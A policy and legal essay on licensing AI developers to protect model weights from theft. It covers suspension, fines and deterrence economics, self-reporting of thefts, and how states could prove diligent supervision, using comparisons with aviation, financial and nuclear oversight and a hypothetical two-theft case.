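Events in June 2026 show how fast a government can take a model out of use. Kahn (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order of 12 June covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer but kept its other models available. DW reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

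The suspension cut off access to the models within hours, but it would have done little against a thief because the weights still existed. If a supervisor suspended a licence over poor security and did nothing else, it would punish the company and leave the weights as easy to steal as before. It might also weaken security by cutting off the income that pays for guards, or by locking out foreign employees who work on security.

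An AI developer's duties to protect the weights, report intrusions and admit inspectors should continue while its licence is suspended, just as a reactor still needs guards after it shuts down. Its permission to train, copy and use the model should stop. Suspension can also make the weights easier to protect, because a model that nobody is using can be kept on a few drives in a vault instead of the many connected machines needed to serve millions of customers. The supervisor should order the developer to move the weights offline and delete surplus copies, and should restore the licence only after checking that the developer has fixed the problem.

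A smaller step than suspending or revoking the licence would often be enough, such as a ban on new training runs or on storage at one site. A supervisor whose only sanction would shut down a major company may never use it. The nuclear safety convention lists "modification" of a licence alongside suspension and revocation.

No form of suspension works once the weights are public. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control at that point and that controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. Licensing the original developer is not one of these chokepoints.

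### Does due diligence require a licence?

A government that prefers not to license developers has good legal authority for that choice. The Seabed opinion left the choice of measures to the state, and the commentary on the 2001 articles likewise leaves it "entirely up to" governments to decide which measures are necessary and appropriate. Rosen and Covino think the security of most frontier companies leaves them vulnerable to capable states and criminals, but instead of a licence they recommend technical standards for high-security data centres, accredited private verifiers and voluntary help from the NSA in detecting threats.

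The case for a licence rests on Article 6 of the *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, which requires states to authorise risky activities, and any major change to them, in advance. If an operator breaks the terms, the state must terminate the authorisation where necessary. The commentary calls prior authorisation a "fundamental principle" and says states are free to choose its form. But it defines authorisation as permission from a governmental authority, so a register that any company could join would not be enough. It also says enforcement should be much more vigorous for "ultra-hazardous" activities.

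It is hard to argue that international law now requires states to license AI developers. Article 6 would come close to establishing that requirement if it applied, but the articles cover only harm through physical consequences, which probably excludes stolen weights. Most governments that accept a duty of diligence in cyberspace also reject even a general duty to monitor.

A more modest and stronger argument for licensing is that nobody can recover a stolen copy of a model's weights, so a state that acts only after a theft has acted too late. If due diligence covers weights at all, the state needs some way to stop developers from holding dangerous ones until they have shown that they can guard them. A licence is the obvious means, but a statute could achieve much the same by setting a security standard and letting the supervisor order any developer that falls short to stop. The emergency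 orders in the FRONTIER bill would not be enough because they require an imminent catastrophic risk, and a poorly guarded server may not look like one until a theft is under way.

Governments could also keep improvising, as the United States did in June. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) warns that future AI risks will be harder to address case by case. As models become more dangerous, a government that rejects licensing will need better reasons to think its alternative works.

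### Small firms, delay and relocation

Licences tend to favour companies that can afford them. OpenAI, itself an established company, wants federal rules to avoid "locking today's industry structure into law". A capability threshold would spare most small firms, since few of them train models dangerous enough to need a licence. The few that do would still be at a disadvantage, because a secure data centre costs a small firm about as much as a large one. They could rent space in a licensed facility, and Arnold suggests that the government share the costs of security. Large firms would still have some advantage, but the alternative is to let small firms guard dangerous models less well, which would make those firms the obvious targets.

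A three-month wait for each new model would also use up about 40% of the American frontier's lead over China's AI industry, which Rosen and Covino put at seven to eight months. Following the 2001 articles to the letter could mean a longer wait. Under Article 8, a state that finds a risk of significant harm must notify the states likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their replies before it authorises the activity. For a model that criminals could use anywhere, that might mean notifying nearly every state.

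Licensing the company instead of each release avoids most of this delay, because a new model at an already approved security level needs no new licence. The supervisor should also have deadlines. OpenAI's proposal would let developers release a model without penalty if the government failed to finish its evaluation on time. That rule would be risky for weight security, since a legislature could stop supervision by underfunding the supervisor. A better rule would keep an existing licence in force while a renewal application filed on time was pending, but would not let the developer move to a more dangerous class of model without a decision from the supervisor. If the supervisor missed its deadline, the company could ask a court to order it to decide.

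A developer might also move abroad. Article 10 of the 2001 articles lists the possibility of carrying out an activity elsewhere among the factors that states should weigh when they negotiate over a risk. But a frontier developer needs very large data centres, a lot of electricity and specialised staff, so it cannot leave as easily as a shipping company can change its flag. It also could not lawfully take its weights without approval, because the foreign data centre would be a new storage site, though its founders could still emigrate and start again.

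A licence also would not reach companies that were always foreign. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying that the American framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese open models Kimi K3 and Qwen. The same is true of a licence. If comparable foreign models were free to download, guarding American weights would prevent less harm. A home state could fairly argue for lighter conditions on models with such foreign equivalents, but not on the more capable ones that only its own developers have.

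### Who controls the licensing authority?

A government can also use licensing for political ends. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how a government could secretly give one party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a company's release to help a competitor. It says the executive may need a temporary power to restrict models, but calls for disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who favours mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency so that testing does not become a licensing regime.

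A licence limited to security gives officials fewer opportunities for abuse, because its conditions cover buildings, access lists and reports rather than who may use a model or what the model may say. The statute should set out the criteria publicly, require written reasons for a refusal and allow a quick appeal to a court. Inspection findings could remain secret, but a company would at least know what it had to repair.

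In the United States, such a licence would also be easier to defend under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the status of weights unclear but still recommends including free-speech protections in any licensing regime. A rule on how a company stores weights it wants to keep secret hardly restricts its speech. The constitutional dispute would begin if the company decided to publish the weights and the supervisor tried to stop it.

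## What penalties would make the rules count?

Obeying a licence costs a developer money, because it has to buy isolated machines, vet its staff and sometimes delay a training run. If it skips these steps, it keeps the savings unless the supervisor catches it. The law gives little guidance on how large a penalty must be, beyond the requirement in the 2015 fisheries opinion that penalties deter violations and take away the offender's gains, but economists have a more exact test.

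### The deterrence condition

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if *p* × *F* > *s*, where *p* is the chance that the authorities detect and punish neglect, *F* is the penalty, and *s* is what the company saves by neglecting its security. *Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell 2008), a survey of the economics of enforcement, traces the underlying idea to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Its formula sets the fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection, so that a company weighs the damage it might do to others. A supervisor that only wants compliance can base the fine on the company's savings instead, which are much easier to estimate than the harm from a stolen model.

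A hypothetical developer has a turnover of $50 billion and saves $200 million a year by neglecting security. The EU's maximum fine for AI developers, 3% of turnover, would be $1.5 billion. The table compares this fine with California's $1 million cap and with a fine of $1 million a day for a year-long violation.

| Fine | Expected cost at 10% detection | Expected cost at 30% detection | Detection needed to deter |
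|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of turnover ($1.5 billion) | $150 million | $450 million | More than 13% |
| $1 million cap | $100,000 | $300,000 | Impossible |
| $1 million a day for a year ($365 million) | $36.5 million | $109.5 million | More than 55% |

The $1.5 billion fine does not deter a company with a 10% chance of being caught, because it expects to lose $150 million and save $200 million. At 30%, the fine easily deters. The $1 million cap fails even if the supervisor catches every violation, unless a court counts more than 200 separate violations. The daily fine works only if detection is more likely than not and the fine runs from the first day of the lapse. If it runs from the day an inspector finds the problem, a company that fixes it in two days pays $2 million.

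Taking away the company's gains is not enough either. A $200 million fine would cancel the company's savings if the supervisor caught it, but with a 30% chance of detection, the expected fine is only $60 million.

### Trading inspections against fines

The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine, so a supervisor can make up for a low chance of detection with a higher fine, or for a low fine with a higher chance of detection. To deter the hypothetical developer, the fine has to exceed $4 billion if the chance of detection is 5%, but only $667 million if it is 30%.

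More frequent inspections therefore make the same fine a stronger deterrent. Suppose the company's neglect is visible to an inspector for 60 days of the year, and inspectors recognise half of the lapses they come across. By the earlier calculation, a yearly visit gives an 8% chance of detection and quarterly visits give 33%. The expected cost of a $1.5 billion fine rises from $123 million to $495 million, so three extra visits a year make an ineffective fine effective without any change to the statute.

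*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does a similar calculation for data protection in India. In its illustrative example, compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion, and the damage to the company's reputation is worth another billion. The company complies if the chance of both a breach and a punishment is above 2.9%. The paper concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. That holds where fines are large compared with the cost of complying. More inspectors would not deter a company that saves $200 million by not complying if fines are capped at $1 million.

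Very high fines are a poor substitute for inspection, although the economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that the cheapest policy is to set the highest possible fine and spend little on detection. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons against this policy, including that people consider very high fines for minor violations unfair. Companies also respond to the chance of detection they perceive, which may differ from the real one. A better reason in the case of model weights is that an inspector who finds a badly guarded server can have it secured before anyone steals from it, which a fine cannot do. A state that relied on enormous fines and little inspection would also struggle to show vigilance.

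More inspections do little unless inspectors look in the right places. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants, choosing the plants for the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself, and their model suggests that inspections targeted by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as random ones. A state supervisor can visit every AI developer, but its inspectors must choose which machines to examine. Even if they come on random dates, they should first check the places where violations are most likely, such as a data centre the company has just moved out of.

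### What the formula leaves out

Reputation can matter as much as the fine. If customers who learned of the neglect took away business worth $1 billion, the hypothetical developer would stand to lose $2.5 billion, and even a 10% chance of detection would deter it. This deterrent only works if customers learn of the neglect, so the supervisor should at least publish the fact that it has penalised a company, once the company has repaired the weakness.

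The company also risks having its own model stolen. Suppose neglecting security raises the yearly chance of a theft by two percentage points, and a theft would cost the company $5 billion in lost advantage. Neglect then costs it an expected $100 million a year. That halves the net saving from neglect, so a 10% chance of the $1.5 billion fine is enough to deter it. Developers of valuable models may therefore need less deterring than the simple formula suggests. But the incentive to protect a model weakens as it ages, and companies have little commercial reason to guard an old copy on a forgotten server.

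Fines can also fail to deter a company that has little revenue or could not pay them. A start-up that has raised billions but sells little would owe almost nothing under a fine based on turnover, which is why the EU's rule has a fixed alternative. A legislature could instead base the fine on what a company spends on AI development. No fine works well against a firm that expects to go bankrupt if things go wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier AI companies would be "judgment-proof", meaning unable to pay for the harm they cause, and considers managers' interest in short-term profits. An executive who expects to leave in two years may save money now and leave a successor to deal with the inspectors.

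### From correction order to criminal charge

A supervisor needs smaller sanctions than a billion-dollar fine, and some that money cannot settle. For an AI developer, the range could look like this:

| Sanction | When to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correction order | An inspector finds a lapse that the company can repair quickly | The company keeps what it saved until then |
| Suspension of training or use | The company misses a deadline, or the lapse exposes a dangerous model | The weights still exist and need guarding |
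| Fine | Neglect saved money, or the same lapse comes back | Shareholders pay, and the managers responsible may not |
| Personal liability | An executive knew of a serious lapse and left it alone | Managers may protect themselves with paperwork |
| Criminal charges | Someone hid a theft or lied to an inspector | Trials are slow and need strong proof |

Starting with mild sanctions saves money and keeps the company cooperative. It also preserves what economists call marginal deterrence. If a late report and a year of hidden thefts carried the same maximum fine, a company that had already missed the reporting deadline would have little reason not to keep hiding thefts. The supervisor still needs the power to skip the milder sanctions, because some failures, such as leaving a dangerous model on an open server, must be fixed immediately.

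There is good evidence for treating repeat offenders more harshly. The US Environmental Protection Agency labels some factories "high priority violators" and fines them more heavily if they offend again. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimated what would happen if the agency treated every violation alike. Damage from air pollution would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and holding the damage constant would take a 519% increase in fines. These results come from a model of factories, which differ from AI developers in many ways, but the reason for them applies to both. A company on its second violation has more to lose from a third, so much of the deterrence comes from the threat of heavier fines, before any are paid.

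Most enforcement stops short of prosecution. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, reports that it carried out over 13,200 inspections in 2024/25. It issued about 3,200 notices requiring improvements and 1,200 prohibiting dangerous work, and completed 246 prosecutions. That is about one notice for every three inspections and one prosecution for every 54. The courts imposed over £33 million in fines, or about £134,000 per prosecution. Fines of that size would not trouble a large AI company, but prohibition notices might, because they stop the work.

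Personal liability is useful where a fine on the company fails to influence the people who run it. Polinsky and Shavell point out that an employer can punish its staff only with money, and an employee can cause far more harm than they could pay for, so the threat of prison may be justified even when the company can afford its fine. The liability should fall on senior people. If the law threatened engineers who forgot about a server, an engineer who later found one would be tempted to say nothing. A fairer rule would require an executive to sign the yearly inventory of weights and make it a crime to knowingly sign a false one.

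### Fining the victim of a theft

A developer whose model weights are stolen is the victim of a crime, and often the only party that knows about it. Suppose a theft the developer hides is discovered 5% of the time. If the law fined a developer $1.5 billion for being robbed, reporting the theft would cost $1.5 billion, while staying silent would have an expected cost of $75 million. The fine would discourage developers from reporting thefts just when the supervisor most needed to know about them.

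Such a rule would also punish companies that had done nothing wrong. A developer that met every condition of its licence and still had its weights stolen by a leading intelligence service should not be fined, much as a diligent state owes no compensation under the Seabed opinion.

The law can penalise a developer for a security lapse instead of for a theft. Polinsky and Shavell compare fining a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with fining it after the tank bursts. The fine for the substandard tank applies more often, so it can be smaller and deter just as well, which helps when companies could not pay for the full harm. It is also the only one of the two that a regulator can impose before a spill.

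Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) prosecuted the operator of Sellafield, the nuclear site that stores much of the country's radioactive waste and plutonium, for breaking its own approved security plan. According to ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024), the company had failed to protect sensitive nuclear information adequately and had skipped yearly tests of its systems. Proof that the company had not followed its plan was enough for a conviction, even though the regulator found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. A licence for an AI developer would provide a similar standard for courts to apply. The fine was small partly because the operator had pleaded guilty and is publicly funded, NucNet reports.

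Penalising only the lapse does not fully solve the reporting problem, because a company that reports a theft knows investigators will look for the weakness that let the thief in. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a breach that began with a cyberattack.

A separate, heavier penalty for concealment can make reporting a theft the better choice for a company. If a company that reports a theft faces a $50 million fine for the lapse behind it, and a hidden theft comes to light 5% of the time, the penalty for hiding it has to exceed $1 billion ($50 million divided by 0.05). Polinsky and Shavell use the same formula for people who lie about their wealth to avoid a fine. The required penalty falls as exposure becomes more likely, to $250 million at 20%. Employees are the most likely source of exposure.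 Unfortunately, New York's legislators removed whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act before it became law, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts.

The remaining tool is a lower fine for companies that promptly report their own violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that this saves the authorities the cost of finding violators and replaces an uncertain large penalty with a certain small one. In theory, the reduced fine need only be slightly below what the company would expect to pay if it kept quiet, so it hardly weakens deterrence. Early notice may also limit the harm, because the supervisor can have the company close the route a thief used before someone steals a newer model the same way. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a safe harbour that would reduce or waive penalties for companies that find violations through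 systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, though it would exclude some serious or bad-faith cases.

Reducing the fine for developers that report a theft weakens deterrence only slightly if most of it comes from regular inspections. Suppose 2% of neglectful developers suffer a theft each year, and the law cuts the fine from $1.5 billion to $50 million for those that report it. The expected penalty for neglect falls by $29 million, but a 30% chance of an inspector finding the lapse and the developer paying the full fine still adds $450 million to it. The reduction should not apply to a weakness that the supervisor had already ordered the developer to repair, since the developer could otherwise ignore the order and still get the lower fine by reporting a theft.

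Aviation has used a similar bargain for decades. An American pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a confidential NASA scheme within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, unless the case involves a crime or an accident.

Figures from two British regulators are consistent with the theory but don't prove it. The *Performance overview* of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) shows that it received 17,431 reports of data breaches in 2025/26, up from 12,412 the year before. *The ICO at a turning point*, by Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues at the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that the ICO formally investigated only 2% of reports, closed 91% with informal advice and took no action on the other 7%. At the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), 2.4% of incident reports in 2024/25 led to preliminary enquiries or an investigation, while the number of reports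 rose by 16%. ONR's *Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report on Great Britain's nuclear industry* (2025) treats the increase as a sign of a good reporting culture.

Companies seem willing to report when a report rarely leads to punishment. But both regimes make reporting compulsory, and reports could have increased simply because more went wrong. The nuclear regulator notes that minor incidents in one loosely defined category can dominate its figures. Nobody can count the thefts that companies did not report.

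### Can a supervisor that never fines be diligent?

In 2024/25 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued two fines under Britain's main data protection law and no enforcement notices, while its reprimands fell from 31 to nine. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25*, called this a severe weakening of regulation and noted that Germany and Spain had each issued more than 200 fines. The ICO defends its approach in *Objective 1*, arguing that working with organisations early lets it spend public money on "prevention rather than punishment".

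The following year it issued eight fines under the same law, worth £32.4 million, and two enforcement notices. That is fewer than one fine for every 2,000 breach reports, and not all eight fines followed from such reports. Fines are also slow to become final. MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026) notes that £18.3 million of the regulator's £33.8 million total, which includes fines under other rules, was still under appeal.

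The number of fines is a crude measure of a regulator, since one fine of £14 million may deter more than a hundred small ones. A regulator may issue few fines because companies obey or because nobody checks. International law does not oblige a state to fine any particular company, so a state can reasonably argue that it meets its duty of due diligence if companies promptly obey its supervisor's correction orders.

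The weakness of that case is that if the worst outcome of an inspection is an order to start obeying, a company does best to neglect its security until an inspector comes. With one visit a year at an unpredictable time, the invented developer would keep on average about $100 million of its $200 million before it was told to stop. A resident inspector who noticed the neglect within a week would leave it less than $4 million. A supervisor could therefore manage almost without fines if its inspectors were nearly always present, but not if they visited only once a year.

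Sellafield shows how long a regulator can wait before it prosecutes. The failings ran from 2019 to 2023, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) said that it had known about them for a considerable time and that the company had not responded effectively to its interventions. The prosecution was the first under security regulations dating from 2003, according to Computer Weekly. Afterwards ONR kept the company's cyber security at its highest level of attention until November 2025, when it lowered the level by one step after checking seven agreed improvements. It then set five more for the next two years, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026).

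The follow-up at Sellafield is a good model for a supervisor of AI developers because scrutiny continued after the fine, but the delay before the fine should not be copied. Sellafield was lucky that nobody seems to have exploited its weaknesses, and a developer's weights could be stolen on any day of a four-year delay. A supervisor can reasonably forgive a first lapse if the company fixes it on time. If the company misses the deadline, the supervisor should impose a suspension or fine unless it can give a good reason for waiting, since Italy lost the *Terra dei Fuochi* case partly because it was slow to act on a known danger.

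## What record would prove that a state supervises its developers?

A government accused of poor supervision would have to rely mostly on what its officials wrote down before the theft. In the South China Sea arbitration, China lost on the harvesting of giant clams partly because the tribunal found no evidence of enforcement in the record. A minister's assurance after a theft that everyone had taken security seriously would not make up for missing records of enforcement.

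### Seven kinds of evidence

Courts compare what a state did with what it knew and could have done. For an AI developer's home state, seven kinds of evidence would matter most, though officials could fake some of them without visiting the developer.

| Evidence | What the state would produce | How it could mislead | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | A statute with powers to enter, order repairs and punish | Nobody has ever used the powers | Ask when an official last used each one |
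| Money and staff | Budget, filled posts, inspectors' qualifications | Generalists fill posts meant for security engineers | Payroll records and interviews |
| Inspections | Dates, places and hours on site | Officials count a review of documents as a visit | The company's visitor logs |
| Findings and repairs | The date of each finding and of its repair | Officials close a finding on the company's word | Retest a sample of repairs |
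| Sanctions | Orders, suspensions and fines | The company has never paid the fine | Court files and treasury receipts |
| Warnings | Each warning, the action that followed and the reply | The reply is only a polite acknowledgement | The sender's copy |
| Reviews of the rules | Dated reviews, with reasons for each change | Someone puts a new date on the old text | Compare the versions |

Legal powers and reviews of the rules are the weakest evidence, because a government can produce both without visiting a developer. Inspection dates are harder to fake because the developer keeps its own visitor log. A warning from a foreign government is even harder to hide, since that government has good reason to keep a copy.

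Repair times need a careful definition. Suppose a company repairs 19 of 20 findings in five days each and leaves the other open for 14 months. If the supervisor counts only closed findings, the average is five days. Including the open finding raises the average to 26 days, which may still seem acceptable. A reviewer should therefore also ask for the age of the oldest open finding.

### How aviation scores supervision

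The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, audits how well governments supervise airlines, airports and other operators. Its auditors use a standard list of questions, which had 790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements" of a supervisory system. A state's score is the number of satisfactory answers divided by the number of questions that apply to it. If the auditors cannot get enough evidence that a state complies, they record a deficiency, so a state that supervises well still loses points if it keeps poor records.

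ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives average scores for 159 states:

| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| Authorities and their resources | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Guidance and tools for inspectors | 63.8% | 71.7% |
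| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

In aviation safety, states do best at passing laws and worst at getting problems fixed. Over ten years, the score for law rose by 4.4 points and the score for resolving problems by only 2, so the gap has widened. In western and central Africa, the 2024 averages were 83% for law and 36% for resolving problems. About 40% of all states had no working procedure for graduated penalties, such as fines or suspensions, against airlines that failed to correct deficiencies in time. The worldwide average for all elements rose slightly to 69% in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, and resolving problems was still among the weakest areas.

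ICAO can check some corrections from its headquarters, mainly those to laws, regulations and written procedures. It generally has to send a team to check what inspectors do. An AI review should follow the same rule, because reviewers can read a government's statute remotely but would have to visit to see how its inspectors work.

The score has weaknesses that an AI version would share. Every question counts equally, so a state could score 95% and still fail the few questions about whether anyone repairs dangerous faults. ICAO partly corrects for this with separate scores for priority questions and for the three elements that concern implementation. Scores also go out of date. When ICAO compared successive audits of the same states, scores fell in 39 of 89 comparisons, by about 15 points on average. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), a newsletter about the programme, reports that officials are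 only now exploring time limits on old results.

States also know the questions in advance and can prepare for a visit or put it off. ICAO recorded 20 audit activities and seven postponements in 2025. Nigeria's score for airports rose from 57.5% in a 2023 audit to a preliminary 95.16% in April 2026, according to African Pilot (2026). The airports may well have become much safer, but it is impossible to tell from the score alone how much of the rise came from better supervision rather than better preparation. ICAO has trained more than 110 auditors to tell whether the safety management systems it now asks about exist only on paper.

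### Law and results in financial reviews

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, assesses a country's laws and their results separately. Experts from other countries rate the country's "technical compliance" with each standard on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. They then judge "effectiveness" against 11 outcomes (FATF 2013). Effectiveness is the focus of the experts' visit, and the country has to prove that its system works, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*.

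A peer review requires the state to show that it was diligent, whereas in court the claimant has to prove a lack of diligence. A review could therefore give a claimant evidence it could not collect itself, though a favorable one would help the accused state just as much.

CoinGeek, a trade publication, reported FATF figures from an earlier round in which 76% of countries were satisfactory on technical compliance but only 21% on effectiveness. A government that cited only its statute would be relying on the easier test.

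The current round puts more weight on results. In February 2026 the member governments adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore. FATF (2026) says that countries in this round can receive a list of key actions with deadlines. Each round lasts six years, and a country has three years to correct key deficiencies before it risks being publicly identified, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF’s fifth round procedures introduce a risk-based, time-sensitive evaluation cycle*. Those intervals are far too long for reviewing how states supervise the security of model weights. A government that knows roughly when its turn will come can rush through a few prosecutions beforehand.

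Effectiveness would also be harder to judge in AI security than in finance. Financial assessors can at least look at convictions and seized assets. An absence of known thefts is weak evidence that model weights are secure, so reviewers would have to rely more on repair times and attack exercises.

### Nuclear missions by invitation

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the review closest in subject to weight security. Its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) sends experts to examine how a country protects nuclear material and facilities against theft and sabotage. The country requests the mission and chooses from five modules, which cover national regulation, nuclear facilities, transport, radioactive material and computer security. The IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025) mentions a sixth module in preparation, on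 accounting for nuclear material, which is roughly equivalent to an inventory check for weights.

Outsiders learn very little from these missions. After eight experts spent 12 days in Bangladesh on the country's first mission since 2009, Nuclear Engineering International reported that they praised the authorities' commitment and considered parts of the regulatory framework to be at an early stage. The news report gave no score and described no particular weakness. In Britain, the mission's report goes to the government and is highly confidential, according to ONR's *IAEA International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) missions*.

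A state can leave out a module it would do badly on, and the IAEA returns to check progress only if asked. Missions are also infrequent. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) counts five in the year to June 2025, and more than 60 countries have hosted one since 1996. The Stanley Center's *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (2016) recommended making the missions general and linking them to national assessments of whether operators comply with their licences. For AI, a similar link would let visiting experts check the supervisor's findings against conditions at the developer.

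Hosting a mission is decent evidence of good faith, but it also creates a legal risk. If the experts report a weakness and the government ignores it, the government's own files will contain a confidential report showing when it was warned.

Inspections can reveal poor security even when owners have prepared for them. By 1998, mock attackers had tested 57 American nuclear plants, and 27 had failed to stop them even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. These figures come from *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. Failure after weeks of preparation is strong evidence of a weakness, but a pass under those conditions is little evidence of how secure a plant is on an ordinary day.

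An AI review would also need suitable reviewers. Few countries host frontier developers, and the United States and China would be very unlikely to admit each other's experts to their developers' server rooms. The Bangladesh team included both Russians and Americans, which shows that rivals can work together in a third country. But reviews of the leading AI states could more realistically use experts from allies or from countries without a frontier developer.

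### What can other governments see?

A supervisor could divide its evidence by audience:

| Audience | What it receives |
|---|---|
| The public | Rules, budget, filled posts, numbers of inspections and findings, penalties after repair |
| Other governments, in confidence | Scores for each part of the system, the age of the oldest open finding, and notice of any serious weakness still open after its deadline |
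| A visiting team | Visitor logs, payroll, replies to warnings, and a sample of repaired findings |
| Only the supervisor and the company | The place and nature of open weaknesses |

The NRC already publishes most of the record described in the first row. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 162 security inspections in 2025 and 64 findings, two of which led to escalated enforcement. It also lists 33 mock-attack exercises and rates two of them ineffective. The details are in a separate document that is kept from the public because attackers could use them.

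Such totals show that inspectors inspected sites and found problems, but trends in them can be hard to interpret. The NRC carried out 10% fewer inspections in 2025 than in 2024 and made 48% fewer findings. It attributes the drop largely to fewer findings in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, and to focusing inspections on the greatest risks. Either safer plants or less demanding inspections could produce these figures.

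In April 2026 the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved a security inspection programme that would use about half the resources of the previous one, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticises the programme for phasing out agency-led mock attacks. A state can reduce inspections and still be diligent, but it should record its reasons when it does so. The NRC cites 25 years of experience, which no AI supervisor has.

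Someone outside the inspection team should also check its work. The NRC has an inspector general for this, whose office examined the agency's cyber inspections in its *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026).

For the second row, ICAO's audits of aviation security, which are separate from its safety audits, are a good model. ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* explains that every member state can use a secure website to see two charts about an audited country, one showing how far it has implemented its supervisory system and the other how well it complies with the security standards. If auditors find a lapse that puts aviation at immediate risk, the country gets written notice within 15 days of the debriefing and then has at most 15 days to act. If it fails to do so, ICAO tells all member states that a serious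 concern remains unresolved, without describing it. A similar notice about an AI developer would let other governments prepare their hospitals and power companies, but if it leaked, thieves would also know where to look.

A visiting team could confirm repairs without learning about weaknesses still listed as open. It would choose closed findings at random by number and watch the state's own inspectors retest them. If 10 of 100 findings had been recorded as repaired when they were not, a sample of 20 would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. The team would see some weaknesses, but only ones the company was supposed to have repaired.

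The supervisor could also prove that it had not rewritten its log after a theft. Each month it would send other governments a hash of the log, a short code computed from the file. Changing a single date in the file would produce a different code. If the supervisor adds a long random string to the file before computing the code, nobody can work out the contents from the code. In a dispute, the state could show judges the log under seal and let them check that the codes match. That would prove the entries existed when the codes were sent, although an official could still have recorded a visit that never took place.

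Outsiders who see only repaired findings cannot tell what the inspectors missed. The visiting team could test this by arranging for a few people at the company to put a dummy weights file on an unlisted server. If the next inspection misses the file, the team learns that the supervisor's inspections have a gap, without seeing a real weakness in the company's security.

### Two thefts and a verdict

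In a hypothetical case, State A has a strict statute and can fine its developer billions. The state's supervisor has carried out one review in two years, entirely on paper. The supervisor noted that a contractor's account gave access to the weights with only a password. The company promised to fix this, and nobody checked whether it had. Fourteen months later, a thief bought the password and copied the weights.

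State B can impose only modest fines, but its inspectors visit every quarter and its developer fixes most of the problems they find within days. A thief copied the developer's weights by exploiting a flaw, unknown to defenders, in a common type of chip. Criminals used both stolen models to attack hospitals in State C, and State C brought claims against both governments. The verdict below is based on the assumption that due diligence covers the security of weights, which a court might not accept.

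State A had actual knowledge of the weakness because its own review had identified it, so a court would not need to ask what the state should have known. State B knew that thieves wanted the weights but had no warning about the chip.

State A also had the capacity to act, since it could have ordered the company to close the account, which would have taken an afternoon. Its large fines would count against it because they show how much power it left unused. State B could not order the repair of a flaw nobody knew about, but State C could argue that another safeguard, such as an alarm on very large transfers, should have stopped the theft. State B would have a good answer if its inspectors had tested the alarm at their last visit, but a much weaker one if they had never tested it.

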